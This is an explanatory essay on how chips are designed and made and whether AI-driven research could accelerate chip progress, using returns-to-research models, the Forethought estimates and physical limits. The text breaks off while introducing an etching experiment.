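# Whether AI Could Speed Up Progress in Computer Chips

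## How chips improve and which steps AI could speed up

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon that carries transistors, which are electrical switches, and the metal wires that connect them. Chips have improved for more than half a century at a pace that very few technologies have matched. The journalist Samuel Moore wrote in *The Node Is Nonsense* (2020) that since 1971 the linear dimensions of a transistor had shrunk by a factor of roughly 1,000, while the number of transistors on one chip had grown by a factor of about 15 million. Making transistors a thousand times shorter and narrower fits a million times as many into the same area, so the remaining factor of 15 must have come from larger chips and tighter arrangement.

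AI systems run on these chips, and chip companies have begun using AI to help design them. Forecasters disagree widely about how much faster chips could improve if AI did part of the work, or eventually nearly all of it. Much of the disagreement is about which steps in making a chip consist of thinking, which of calculation, and which of handling physical material.

### From specification to data centre

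Work on an accelerator, the kind of chip Nvidia sells for training and running AI models, begins with a specification. Architects decide how many multiplications per second the chip should perform and in which number formats, how much memory should sit beside the arithmetic units, and how much power the chip may draw. They test these choices on software models of the chip long before it is made.

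Engineers then write the design as register-transfer level (RTL) code. The code describes which values the chip's registers (its smallest stores of data) hold at one clock tick and how the logic changes those values before the next. A synthesis program translates the RTL into a network of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do one simple logical operation.

While the RTL is being written, verification engineers check that the design meets its specification. They simulate it on very large numbers of test inputs and prove some of its properties mathematically. They have reason to be thorough, because a fault in the silicon may require correcting the design and manufacturing the chip again, whereas a software bug can be patched.

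The next step is physical design, in which engineers use software to place the cells on the chip's surface and route the wires between them. Moving two blocks closer together shortens the wires between them but may create a hot spot or leave no room for other connections. Engineers judge the result by power, performance and area (PPA). The software for synthesis, simulation, placement and routing is called electronic design automation (EDA). Once the layout passes its final checks, the company sends it to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. The industry calls this tape-out.

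A fab prints the layout with light. In the usual method, described in an Asterisk magazine essay on hardware and AI progress, ultraviolet light passes through a patterned plate called a mask and hits a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Chemicals then remove material to leave one layer of the circuit. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) and masks that reflect the light instead of letting it through. At these sizes, optical effects distort the pattern, so a mask with exactly the wanted shapes would print rounded corners and lines of the wrong width. Computational lithography software corrects for this by working backwards from the wanted pattern to the mask shapes that will produce it. Machines then draw the masks with electron beams, and technicians inspect and repair them.

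Inside the fab, each wafer goes through a loop of machines many times. The machines deposit a thin film, coat it, expose it, etch it, clean it and measure the result. A wafer takes months to get through the fab. Engineers must first find settings that make all these steps work, which is called process development. They choose gas flows, temperatures and etching times, run test wafers, measure them, change the settings and repeat. Much of the effort goes into improving yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. Koch and Patel (2025), in *TSMC N2 + Next-Gen SoIC, Intel EMIB-T, Meta 3D Stacked Memory*, reported that, according to an Nvidia presentation, defect rates are now below one per trillion contacts or vias (the vertical links between wiring layers).

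Machines then cut the wafer into separate pieces, called dies, and test them. Packaging joins one or more dies to stacks of memory on a common base. It used to be a minor last step, but Koch and Patel now describe it as the new frontier for adding computing power. This is because a lithography machine can expose only a limited area at once, so a designer who wants a bigger processor has to join several dies. The finished packages go onto boards, the boards into racks and the racks into a data centre. The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) estimated that the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has capacity equivalent to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

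The table sorts the work at each step.

| Step | Thinking | Computing | Physical processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Choosing the architecture | Simulating workloads | None |
| RTL | Writing and revising code | Synthesis into standard cells | None |
| Verification | Deciding what to test, tracing faults | Simulation, automated proof | None, or almost none |
| Physical design | Arranging large blocks, resolving conflicts | Placement, routing, timing checks | None |
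| Mask making | Building the optical models | Computational lithography | Drawing, inspecting and repairing masks |
| Process development | Choosing the next trial, explaining failures | Simulating process steps | Running and measuring test wafers |
| Wafer processing | Diagnosing drops in yield | Analysing sensor data | Depositing, exposing, etching, cleaning |
| Packaging | Designing the package | Simulating heat and signals | Cutting, bonding, testing |
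| Data centre | Planning the system | Simulating networks and cooling | Construction, power supply, installation |

Almost all the work before tape-out is thinking and computing, so an AI system could in principle do it without any physical work. After tape-out, physical processing takes most of the time, although computational lithography is a large step that consists entirely of calculation. Process development involves both kinds of work. An engineer figuring out why a film came out uneven is thinking as much as one writing RTL, but she can't check her answer until another wafer has gone through the machines.

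### Three sources of progress

The world's supply of computing can grow because manufacturers print smaller features, designers make better use of a given manufacturing technology, or factories produce more chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) groups the first two as chip technology, which covers all the research and design that improves the quality of chips without adding factories. This work happens at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC, which manufactures them for others, and the Dutch company ASML, which builds the lithography machines. Chip production refers to the quantity of chips, and covers building and running the factories and supplying them with materials. The two categories overlap slightly, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote, because a better manufacturing process can also let an existing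 factory produce more chips.

Higher spending has contributed far more to the recent growth in AI computing power sold than improvements in performance per dollar. Epoch AI tracks sales of 24 kinds of AI chip. In constant 2025 dollars, buyers spent about $3.8 billion on them in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, some 16 times as much. Over the same period, the performance that an average dollar bought rose by a factor of about 2.5, so the computing power sold per quarter grew roughly fortyfold. The sixteenfold rise in spending doesn't imply that factory capacity grew as much, because some of the money paid for more expensive chips, and chipmakers can also switch existing capacity from other products to AI chips.

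### What a node name means

Manufacturers sell their technology in generations called process nodes, with names like "7 nm" or "3 nm". These names once measured feature size, the dimensions of the smallest structures on the chip. Moore explains that through the 1970s and 1980s the number stood for both the length of a transistor's gate (the part that switches the current) and half the distance from the start of one metal wire to the start of the next, which were about equal. Each generation made these features about 30 percent smaller. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5, each transistor then took up about half the area, and about twice as many fitted on a chip.

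In the mid-1990s the lengths stopped matching. Chipmakers shrank the gate faster than everything else, so the "130 nm" node had 70 nm gates. Later, gates became longer than the node name implied. When Intel adopted a new transistor shape at "22 nm" in 2011, the gates measured 26 nm, half the wire spacing was 40 nm, and the thin fins of silicon that carried the current were 8 nm wide. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Status of Moore's Law*, Intel's Mark Bohr admitted that he could not point to any one dimension of a 32 nm chip that measured 32 nm. The names aren't comparable between companies either. According to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*, "2 nm" from TSMC, Intel and Samsung can correspond to three different combinations of gate and wire spacing.

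Engineers who want a real measure use two spacings. The contacted gate pitch is the minimum distance from one transistor's gate to the next, and the metal pitch is the minimum distance between neighbouring wires. Their product approximates the smallest area a transistor can occupy. Moore reports that the industry's roadmap for the "5 nm" generation gave a contacted gate pitch of 48 nm and a metal pitch of 36 nm.

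TSMC's "2 nm" node, N2, which entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025, is an example of what a new generation now brings. Tom's Hardware lists TSMC's design targets for N2 as 10 to 15 percent more speed at the same power, or 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed, compared with N3E, the improved version of the previous node. A chip with the usual mix of logic, memory and analogue circuits fits 15 percent more transistors in the same area, and pure logic fits up to 20 percent more. The next table compares these figures with those TSMC gives for other generations in its descriptions of N3E, N7 and the coming A14.

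| New node against old | Speed at same power | Power at same speed | Logic density |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 over N16 | up to 30% higher | 55% lower | 3 times |
| N3E over N5 | about 20% higher | over 30% lower | about 1.6 times |
| N2 over N3E | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | up to 1.2 times |
| A14 over N2 (planned for 2028) | up to 15% higher | up to 30% lower | over 1.2 times |

These are TSMC's figures for its own products, and the first row somewhat overstates past gains per node because it skips the 10 nm node between N16 and N7. Even so, density gains have clearly shrunk a good deal, while power savings have held up better. If the names were lengths, going from "5 nm" to "2 nm" would fit 6.25 times as many transistors into the same area, but multiplying TSMC's figures gives about 1.9 times for logic. On-chip memory has improved even less. James's *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*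 reports that memory cells in N3E are no smaller than in N5, and that the original N3 cut the gate pitch by just 6 nm.

Some of the gains from a new node no longer come from smaller features. Koch and Patel found that a new way of making the tungsten contacts to the gates in N2 lowered the product of resistance and capacitance, which determines how quickly a signal can pass, by 55 percent. That alone made a test circuit more than 6 percent faster. TSMC also redesigned the patterning of one dense wiring layer and so needed several fewer EUV masks. For its A16 node, TSMC plans to move the power wiring to the back of the wafer. It expects A16 to be 8 to 10 percent faster than N2P, an improved N2, and to use 15 to 20 percent less power, with at most 10 percent more density. According to the trade newsletter SemiAnalysis, back-side power leaves more room at the front for signal wires, so designers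 can use shorter standard cells and pack logic more tightly without shrinking the structures underneath.

Paolo Gargini, who chaired the industry's roadmap, told Moore in 2020 that lithography would reach its limit for shrinking transistors around 2029, after which chipmakers would have to stack transistors in layers. Kressel, in *The end of Moore's Law*, cites industry forecasts that density will take about ten years to double, compared with two in the past. He argues that computing won't stagnate, because three-dimensional structures and closer packaging of logic with memory can keep raising the performance of whole systems.

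### Why FLOP per dollar can rise while features barely shrink

Buyers of computing care more about how much arithmetic their money buys than about pitches. A common measure is FLOP per dollar, where a FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. In practice, statisticians divide a chip's operations per second by its purchase price. For example, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses theoretical peak speed and inflation-adjusted prices.

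Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips sold has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023 (with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent), or a doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, but performance per dollar then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. At its late-2025 price, the Blackwell chip GB200 offered about 1.8 times the performance per dollar of an H100, and its successor GB300 about 2.3 times. These gains came with little change in feature size, since TSMC makes the H100 and the Blackwell chips on customised variants of the same 5 nm process family.

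The gain therefore came from elsewhere, and design is a likely source. An AI model spends most of its operations on multiplying large grids of numbers, so designers give much of the chip to units that do only that (Nvidia calls them tensor cores) and leave out machinery that a general-purpose processor needs. They can also use numbers with fewer bits. A circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers is much smaller than one for 16-bit numbers, and neural networks tolerate the loss of precision surprisingly well. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman) reports growth of 36 percent a year at a fixed 16-bit precision and counts new number formats and tensor cores as additional improvements. Packaging contributes too, as in a Blackwell processor, which joins two large dies that work as one.

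The same pattern is stronger over a longer period. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its 2016 P100 but performs roughly 200 times as well, so it delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar. TSMC made the P100 at 16 nm. Logic density tripled between that process and N7 and rose again with N5, but the total increase was well under tenfold, so most of the 200-fold gain must have come from architecture, number formats, larger packages and faster circuits.

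FLOP per dollar is an imperfect measure of technical progress. Prices include the seller's profit, so a price cut raises FLOP per dollar even if the chip is unchanged. In Epoch AI's table, Google's TPU v6e provides nearly 5.9 times as many FLOP per dollar as Nvidia's H100, but Google designs the TPU for itself and Epoch AI counts only what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the H100's price includes Nvidia's considerable margin. A chip with twice the peak FLOP per dollar may also do much less than twice the useful work, because arithmetic units often sit idle while data travel to and from memory. Asterisk reported around 2023 that peak FLOP had grown 90,000-fold over twenty years, while memory bandwidth had grown 30-fold.

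### Machines that design machines

The idea that computers might take over this work dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Good argued that because "the design of machines is one of these intellectual activities", such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this an intelligence explosion.

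Good's premise covers designing, but a better chip design improves nothing until somebody builds it. Davidson and colleagues split the feedback into separate loops with different delays. When AI improves its own software, the delay is about three months, the time it takes to train a new model. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run better AI. They say printing of a new design can start within weeks, but manufacturers would need about a year to print as many chips as already exist. An improvement to an EUV machine takes longer to reach production than a new chip layout, because ASML must build the machine and a fab must install it. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build the factories, and each new fab takes years.

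They also expect AI to take over chip research later than software research. Much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside companies that don't train AI models, so there is little data to train AI on. The tasks are also more varied, and checking an answer often takes a physical experiment. They still call chip technology "virtual" because they define automating it as automating only the cognitive work, so people or machines would still have to run the experiments.

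Sceptics expect AI to help only a little, mainly because of these obstacles. They argue that lithography, process engineering and layout depend on specialised knowledge that nobody has written down, on slow physical trials and on enormous amounts of capital. AI could supply more thinking, but in their view a shortage of thinking was seldom the main constraint.

Optimists, including Davidson and his co-authors, accept that the obstacles exist but still expect large gains. Better design has already raised FLOP per dollar with feature sizes nearly unchanged, and AI could supply far more design and research effort than the industry can hire. How much that effort would improve chips depends on the returns to research, that is, on how much past increases in research have improved them. Better chips would then help improve AI.

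Suppose thinking and computing take half the time needed to develop a new node, and AI reduces that half to nothing. Development would be only twice as fast, because the physical work would take as long as before. If thinking and computing took 90 percent of the time, development would be ten times as fast. But this assumes engineers need as many physical trials as before. If AI could choose trials so well that engineers learned as much from ten test wafers as from a hundred, the physical work would take less time too, and a sceptic who counted only the time saved on thinking and computing would underestimate the possible speedup.

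## What past research effort implies for AI-driven progress

If AI takes over the thinking in chip research, research effort could grow far faster than it ever has. Economists have measured how much chips improved as effort grew in the past, and forecasters use those measurements to estimate what a much larger increase would do. Most forecasters start from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017). It examines research in several industries, including the chip research behind Moore's law, the pattern that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

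### Eighteen times the effort for the same pace

The economists began with the research and development budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 chip equipment makers. Companies such as IBM and Samsung also do research unrelated to chips, so the economists used patent records to estimate the share spent on semiconductors. They then divided each year's total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. This gives the number of skilled people the budget could have hired, although some of the money went to equipment and materials.

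Measured this way, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.8 percent a year. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) also report an increase of more than 18 times in the version published in the *American Economic Review*. Over the same period, the number of transistors per chip kept growing at a continuous rate of about 35 percent a year, which is equivalent to doubling every two years. Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, so productivity in chips fell to about one eighteenth of its 1971 level, halving about every ten years.

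The factor of 18 depends on which spending counts. When the economists counted only the part of each firm's budget that matched its share of semiconductor patents, effort rose 8-fold. When they counted only Intel and AMD, it rose 352-fold, but Intel accounted for 0.4 percent of the industry's R&D in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one company. Effort rose in every version. The economists worried most about missing the early research of firms that have since disappeared, which would make the increase look too large, so they took care to include companies such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor.

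The chip industry's extra research effort achieved a great deal, even though multiplying effort by 18 didn't make progress any faster. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, a two-million-fold increase. This history therefore doesn't imply that more effort, from AI or anyone else, would do little for chips. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argued similarly, using slightly different figures, that after 25 doublings a chip is some 32 million times as dense, so it is hardly surprising that the next doubling takes 25 times as many researchers as the first.

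### Returns to research

Forecasters usually express how much research improves a technology with a number called r, the returns to research. It is the number of times the technology's output measure doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. Cumulative input is all the research done so far, which counts because today's chips build on all of it. If r is 3, doubling cumulative research doubles the quality of chips three times, making them eight times as good. As a formula, A is proportional to C^r, where A is the quality of chips and C is cumulative research.

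The value of r for Moore's law follows from the growth model that Bloom and colleagues used. In this model, the growth rate of A depends on the number of researchers S and on how good chips already are:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

Here α is a constant, and β measures how quickly further improvement gets harder. For A to grow at a steady rate, S has to grow β times as fast as A. Transistor counts grew 35 percent a year and research effort grew about 7 percent, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. Adding up the effort over time turns the equation into A^β = αβC, so A is proportional to C^(1/β), and r is 1/β, or 5.

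An r of 5 means that each doubling of chip quality takes 2^(1/5) times as much research as the one before, or about 15 percent more. This small increase compounds, so after 21 doublings the required effort has grown by a factor of 2^(21/5), or about 18. Productivity per researcher fell by the same factor. A high r is therefore compatible with a steep fall in productivity, and in this model both describe the same data.

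Chips have the mildest diminishing returns of any case for which Bloom and colleagues report a positive β. The β for the American economy as a whole is 3.4, and for corn yields it is between 4.5 and 7.2. Research productivity still fell faster in chips than in the whole economy, because research effort on chips grew so fast. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips was strong enough to make the extra research worth paying for.

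Whether AI-driven progress would speed up by itself depends on whether r is greater than 1. Suppose AI does all the research on chips, and a fixed budget pays for the chips it runs on. Chips that are twice as good per dollar then run twice as many AI researchers, so the amount of research done each year is proportional to A, and therefore to C^r. With k for a constant, this gives:

yearly addition to C = k × C^r

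growth rate of C = k × C^(r−1)

As research accumulates, the growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1. If r = 2, for example, doubling cumulative research makes chips four times as good, and research then runs four times as fast. The next doubling requires twice as much research, but at four times the speed it takes half as long. If r = 0.5, research runs only 1.4 times as fast after the first doubling, so the next one takes 1.4 times as long.

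Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, give human population as a historical example. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land, and they came up with better ways of farming it.

The derivation leaves out delays in fabs, which limit how quickly each round can follow the last, even if r is very high.

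### How Forethought arrives at 65 percent

Davidson and his co-authors estimate that there is very roughly a 65 percent chance that better chips would speed up AI's research on chips enough for progress to accelerate, even without better software or more factories. They published the estimate through Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

The starting point is an r of about 5, from Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). Davidson took the R&D spending data of Bloom and colleagues, extended them beyond 2015 and adjusted them for inflation. He measured output in FLOP per dollar instead of the number of transistors. To get r, he divided the growth rate of FLOP per dollar by the growth rate of cumulative research spending.

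| Period | Growth of cumulative research per year | Growth of FLOP per dollar per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 8.5% | 61% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 5.4% | 23% | 4.3 |
| 1970–2018 | 7.9% | 53% | 6.7 |
| 2006–2022, graphics processors | 5.4% | 28% | 5.2 |

Davidson chose 5.2, the figure for graphics processors (GPUs), the family of chips that includes Nvidia's accelerators. This is very close to the 5 implied by Bloom and colleagues' β, but the agreement is less reassuring than it looks because both estimates use the same spending data and differ mainly in what they count as output. Davidson described the numbers in this part of his report as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

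One reason 5 may be too high is that Davidson credits R&D with the whole improvement in FLOP per dollar. Some of it may have come from larger factories, experience in running them, or lower profit margins, and more research wouldn't reproduce those gains.

The estimate of r also depends heavily on which research is counted. Davidson reports that Nvidia's R&D spending grew at 14 percent a year from 2005 to 2021, almost the same period as the GPU row in the table. If Nvidia's research were the only relevant input, 28 percent growth in FLOP per dollar would imply an r of about 2. That measure is surely too narrow, since research at TSMC, ASML and many other companies also improved Nvidia's chips, and TSMC's R&D grew by only 4 to 5 percent a year. Davidson thinks research on AI chips is probably the better measure over short periods, when designers adapt existing process nodes to AI. Over longer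 periods, chips depend on a much wider range of research, including materials science.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill then adjust the 5 in several steps:

- **From 5 to 3.** The 5 covers all inputs to research, including equipment and materials, but AI would replace only the thinking. They assume that thinking makes up 60 percent of the inputs, and 0.6 × 5 is 3. They cite no source for the 60 percent.
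- **From 3 to 6.** Better chips can run more copies of an AI model, and they can also train a more capable one. Davidson estimated that doubling the size of a training run makes each unit of computing between two and four times as productive when the model is used. Taking the lower figure, chips that are twice as good do four times as much research. This doubles r.
- **From 6 to 4.** Returns fall over time as researchers use up the easier improvements. The reduction by a third is a rough guess.

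They lower their estimate of r once more, without saying by how much, because some experts believe that current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. They conclude that r is still likely to be "comfortably above 1".

r stays well above 1 only if most of these steps hold. Starting from an r of 2 instead of 5, the same steps give 1.6. Leaving out the doubling for more capable models as well would lower r to 0.8, and progress would no longer accelerate. The 60 percent estimate for the share of thinking matters less, because if the starting value of 5 and the other adjustments are right, the share could be as low as 15 percent before r fell below 1. A larger problem is that this step treats the share as constant.

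The 65 percent applies to a world in which AI has already automated all the cognitive work and regulation and other human decisions don't get in the way. Davidson and colleagues, who call their paper a rough research note, say that accounting for such obstacles would lower the probability. The figure is also only the probability that progress would accelerate, and it gives little information about how fast progress would be at the beginning or how long the acceleration would last.

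They also estimated the chances that the other feedback loops would accelerate AI progress: about 50 percent for better software alone, 80 percent for more chip production alone, 75 percent for software and chip technology together, and 90 percent for all three. Combining loops raises the chance because their r values add up, so each loop needs to contribute less. The increase is limited because the same facts could weaken several loops at once. For example, if human researchers are already held up mostly by things other than thinking, extra intelligence would add little to any loop.

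### When thinking grows and equipment does not

Multiplying r by 0.6 is correct if research combines thinking with everything else in a particular way. Let L be the amount of thinking and E the experiments and equipment, and set both to 1 today. The power function that economists call Cobb–Douglas is:

research input = L^0.6 × E^0.4

If E stays fixed, doubling L multiplies research input by 2^0.6, so chip quality doubles 0.6 × 5 = 3 times, as in the Forethought estimate. Because the share stays at 0.6 however large L becomes, research input would rise without limit as L increased, even with no extra machines or test wafers. A thousand times as much thinking would multiply research input by 63.

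Many economists would find this implausible for physical research. They can describe the alternative with a constant-elasticity function, in which one number, the elasticity of substitution, sets how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of 1 gives the power function. An elasticity of 0 means that the inputs work only in fixed proportions, so that extra thinking without extra equipment is useless. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same weights, the function is:

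research input = 1 / (0.6/L + 0.4/E)

As L grows, the first term shrinks toward zero, so with E fixed the research input can't exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5. The formula has the same form as the previous section's calculation of development time, with thinking taking 60 percent of the time.

The next table compares the two functions for illustration only, as nobody has measured these elasticities for chip research. It assumes that r is 5 and that cumulative research has been growing at 5 percent a year, so all past research equals about 20 years of work at today's pace. The FLOP per dollar columns show the factor by which FLOP per dollar would increase after one year of research with the given amount of thinking.

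| Thinking (L) | Research input, power function | FLOP per dollar after a year | Research input, elasticity 0.5 | FLOP per dollar after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (today) | 1 | 1.3 times | 1 | 1.3 times |
| 10 | 4.0 | 2.5 times | 2.2 | 1.7 times |
| 100 | 16 | 18.5 times | 2.46 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 63 | about 1,200 times | 2.50 | 1.8 times |

A 1,200-fold improvement in a year isn't credible, because a single wafer takes months to get through a fab. This result suggests that the power function can't hold over such a wide range when only thinking increases. But even under the cap, FLOP per dollar would grow by 80 percent in the first year instead of 28 percent. That speedup would fade in later years unless equipment grew too.

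The cap matters most for whether progress keeps accelerating. With an elasticity of 0.5, the effective share of thinking falls from 60 percent today to 43 percent once the amount of thinking (L) has doubled, and to 13 percent once it has risen tenfold. Using 13 percent instead of 60 in the Forethought calculation gives an r of about 0.9. The loop would accelerate at first but stop accelerating once L had grown roughly ninefold.

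The cap is very sensitive to the elasticity. At 0.75 it would be about 16 instead of 2.5, and at 0.25 it would be less than 1.4. We can't determine the right value from the historical data, because the spending that Bloom and colleagues counted paid for researchers and equipment together. If both inputs double, research input doubles whatever the elasticity, so data in which they grew together fit every value equally well. Estimating the elasticity would require periods in which one input grew much faster than the other.

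In AI software research, the scarce inputs are researchers and computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative prices of the two to estimate how well one could replace the other, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), Whitfill and Wu's findings are inconclusive. Even a clear answer for software might not apply to chips, because a test wafer is very different from a training run.

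People who expect large gains have several replies to the cap. The simplest is that equipment wouldn't stay fixed, because companies would buy more machines and run more trials if better chips became worth trillions of dollars. Davidson guesses that hardware R&D spending could grow at 17 percent a year once governments and companies recognised what AI was worth, partly because ASML's and Nvidia's R&D had recently grown at 17 and 19 percent. He lets it rise from about $70 billion a year to as much as $2.5 trillion, or about 35 times as much. The same increase in equipment would raise the cap from 2.5 to almost 90, but at 17 percent a year it would take about 20 years.

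Some of the equipment in the formula is computing, which becomes cheaper as chips improve. If computing made up half of the non-thinking input and grew as fast as thinking, the cap would be 5 instead of 2.5. The cap could be much higher for logic design, but a low cap is more plausible for process development.

Another reply is that AI could choose test wafers better, which would have the same effect as raising E. This reply is the hardest to assess from economic data, because past researchers were all human and the quality of their thinking didn't change nearly as much as AI might change it. Experiments that compare trials chosen by AI with trials chosen by engineers would test it better.

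Davidson accepts that such caps exist. In his model of the whole economy, unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed the same. His example is that no amount of thinking can replace the physical inputs needed to build a house. The disagreement is about how high the cap is for chip research and how quickly investment could raise it.

Historical returns are also an imperfect guide to a sudden increase in research, because when many more researchers start work at once, some of them duplicate each other's results. Bloom and colleagues point out that duplication probably matters more when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. As a check on their results, they raised research effort to the power of 0.75. Doing the same to the 63-fold increase in the table would reduce it to about 22-fold.

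### What the 2026 economics paper adds

Cunningham and colleagues derived a general condition under which AI progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs such as human labour. They wrote about AI software, but their condition has the same structure as the Forethought estimate for chips. In their model, progress accelerates only if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the returns to research, the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1 percent more capable, and the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when the technology improves by 1 percent. They measure the returns to research as the growth of the technology divided by the growth of research effort, much as Davidson does. The Forethought figures for chips correspond roughly to 5 × 0.6 × 2, which gives the figure of 6 before the adjustment for falling returns.

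In their models, hardware is an input to AI progress. In the basic version, the computing power available for training is fixed. In a later version, AI can raise economic output or a company's revenue, which then pays for more computing. AI doesn't do research that improves the chips themselves in either version, so the results don't directly confirm or contradict the Forethought estimate.

Drawing on Bloom and colleagues, they cite semiconductors, along with agriculture, as an industry where progress doesn't sustain itself with a fixed number of researchers. In their notation, the relevant elasticity for chips would be 1 − β, or 0.8, and it would have to exceed 1 for progress to sustain itself. Chips would still improve with a fixed number of human researchers, but by a smaller percentage each year. This doesn't conflict with an r above 1 in the AI case, because there better chips provide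 more researchers.

They also warn that any of these numbers could change. AI might quickly improve one part of a technology but not another, producing a temporary "growth spurt". Their example is a computation that requires two processes, whose costs add up. As the first becomes very cheap, the second accounts for most of the total, and improving the first further barely reduces it. Something similar could happen in chips. If arithmetic and moving data to and from memory each accounted for half the cost of running a model, and AI made arithmetic free without improving memory, the total cost would only halve.

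Such estimates are uncertain even for software, where the data are better. They estimate that software progress would become self-sustaining if each one-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests of AI models, raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the gain per point has been about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, and it appears to be rising. In a research note on the website of METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, two of the co-authors called this calibration very loose and said they meant it as a first draft. They had considered whether shortages of data, computing power or experiments would make an acceleration fade, but they didn't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

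### How much room physics leaves

Even if r is well above 1 today, it can't stay there forever. In Davidson's model, r falls towards zero as FLOP per dollar approaches physical limits, so progress accelerates at first and then levels off in an S-shaped curve. Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve by another factor of about a million before it reaches those limits.

A rough calculation of energy use gives a similar figure. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws about 700 watts, so each operation uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules, some 240 million times the minimum for one bit. But an operation has to erase more than one bit. If it erases between 100 and 1,000, energy efficiency could improve by at most a factor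 of about 240,000 to 2.4 million, which is close to six orders of magnitude.

The practical limit could be closer or further away than Landauer's limit. Today's kind of transistor will probably stop improving long before it gets near Landauer's limit, and Davidson and colleagues lowered their estimate in deference to experts who expect this. Getting most of the way to a million-fold improvement would then take a different technology, and past returns from improving the existing one may be a poor guide to how much research that would need. On the other hand, computers that avoid erasing information could in principle use less energy than the limit implies, though nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips. Even a chip that used no electricity would cost money to make, so FLOP per dollar could level off before FLOP per joule.

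A million-fold improvement is about 20 doublings. If each doubling of cumulative research kept producing four doublings of improvement (r = 4), this would take five doublings of cumulative research, bringing the total to 32 times what the industry has done so far. With an r of 2, the total would have to reach about 1,000 times today's level, and with an r of 1, about a million times.

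## Experiments in process development and lithography

The growth models do not show how many physical trials AI would need to develop a manufacturing process. A few research groups have compared trials chosen by software with those chosen by people, nearly always on simulated equipment.

### The argument from specialised knowledge

Sceptics often begin their argument with how people learn this work. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2024, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described developing a node as a search over the settings of every machine in a long sequence. Raising the pressure in one deposition chamber can change the yield, speed and power use of the finished chip. He said the engineers, who have doctorates in chemistry, physics or electrical engineering, also rely a lot on intuition. An etch engineer may know exactly how hydrogen fluoride behaves at different pressures and temperatures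 but know very little about the chip it helps to make.

The other guest, Jon Y, who runs the YouTube channel Asianometry, repeated an explanation he had heard for why America lost much of its skill in etching. Each master taught an apprentice, who later taught the next one, but at some point the apprentices stopped coming, and the tradition continued in Taiwan.

This is hearsay, but it fits what happens when engineers change employers. Liang Mong Song, one of TSMC's most senior researchers, left for Samsung, recruited others from TSMC, and later joined the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. According to the two guests, both companies advanced rapidly after he arrived. Dylan Patel also believed that Chinese hackers already had ASML's files but that its machines were still very difficult to build.

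The tasks also vary widely, and AI developers would have trouble getting data on them because TSMC keeps its recipes secret. New data are expensive, unlike the millions of games that a program learning Go can generate for almost nothing. One trial costs more than a thousand dollars for the wafer, the machine time and the electron microscopy, so engineers typically test about a hundred of the many trillions of possible combinations of settings.

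Secrecy keeps recipes away from AI developers, but a manufacturer could train a model on its own records. Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Takes Aim At Chip Industry Workforce Training* describes tools meant to stop companies from losing knowledge. Skills that nobody has written down are harder to pass on, although an AI that learned quickly from its own trials might manage without them. The cost of trials would remain a problem even for an AI that had read every record at TSMC, because nobody has run the process for a new node before.

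### Engineers against algorithms

In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) measured the value of an engineer's experience. They worked at Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition machines, and turned the development of one etching step into a game. Players had to etch a deep, narrow hole into a film of silicon dioxide using a plasma, a gas of ions and reactive molecules that eats away the material.

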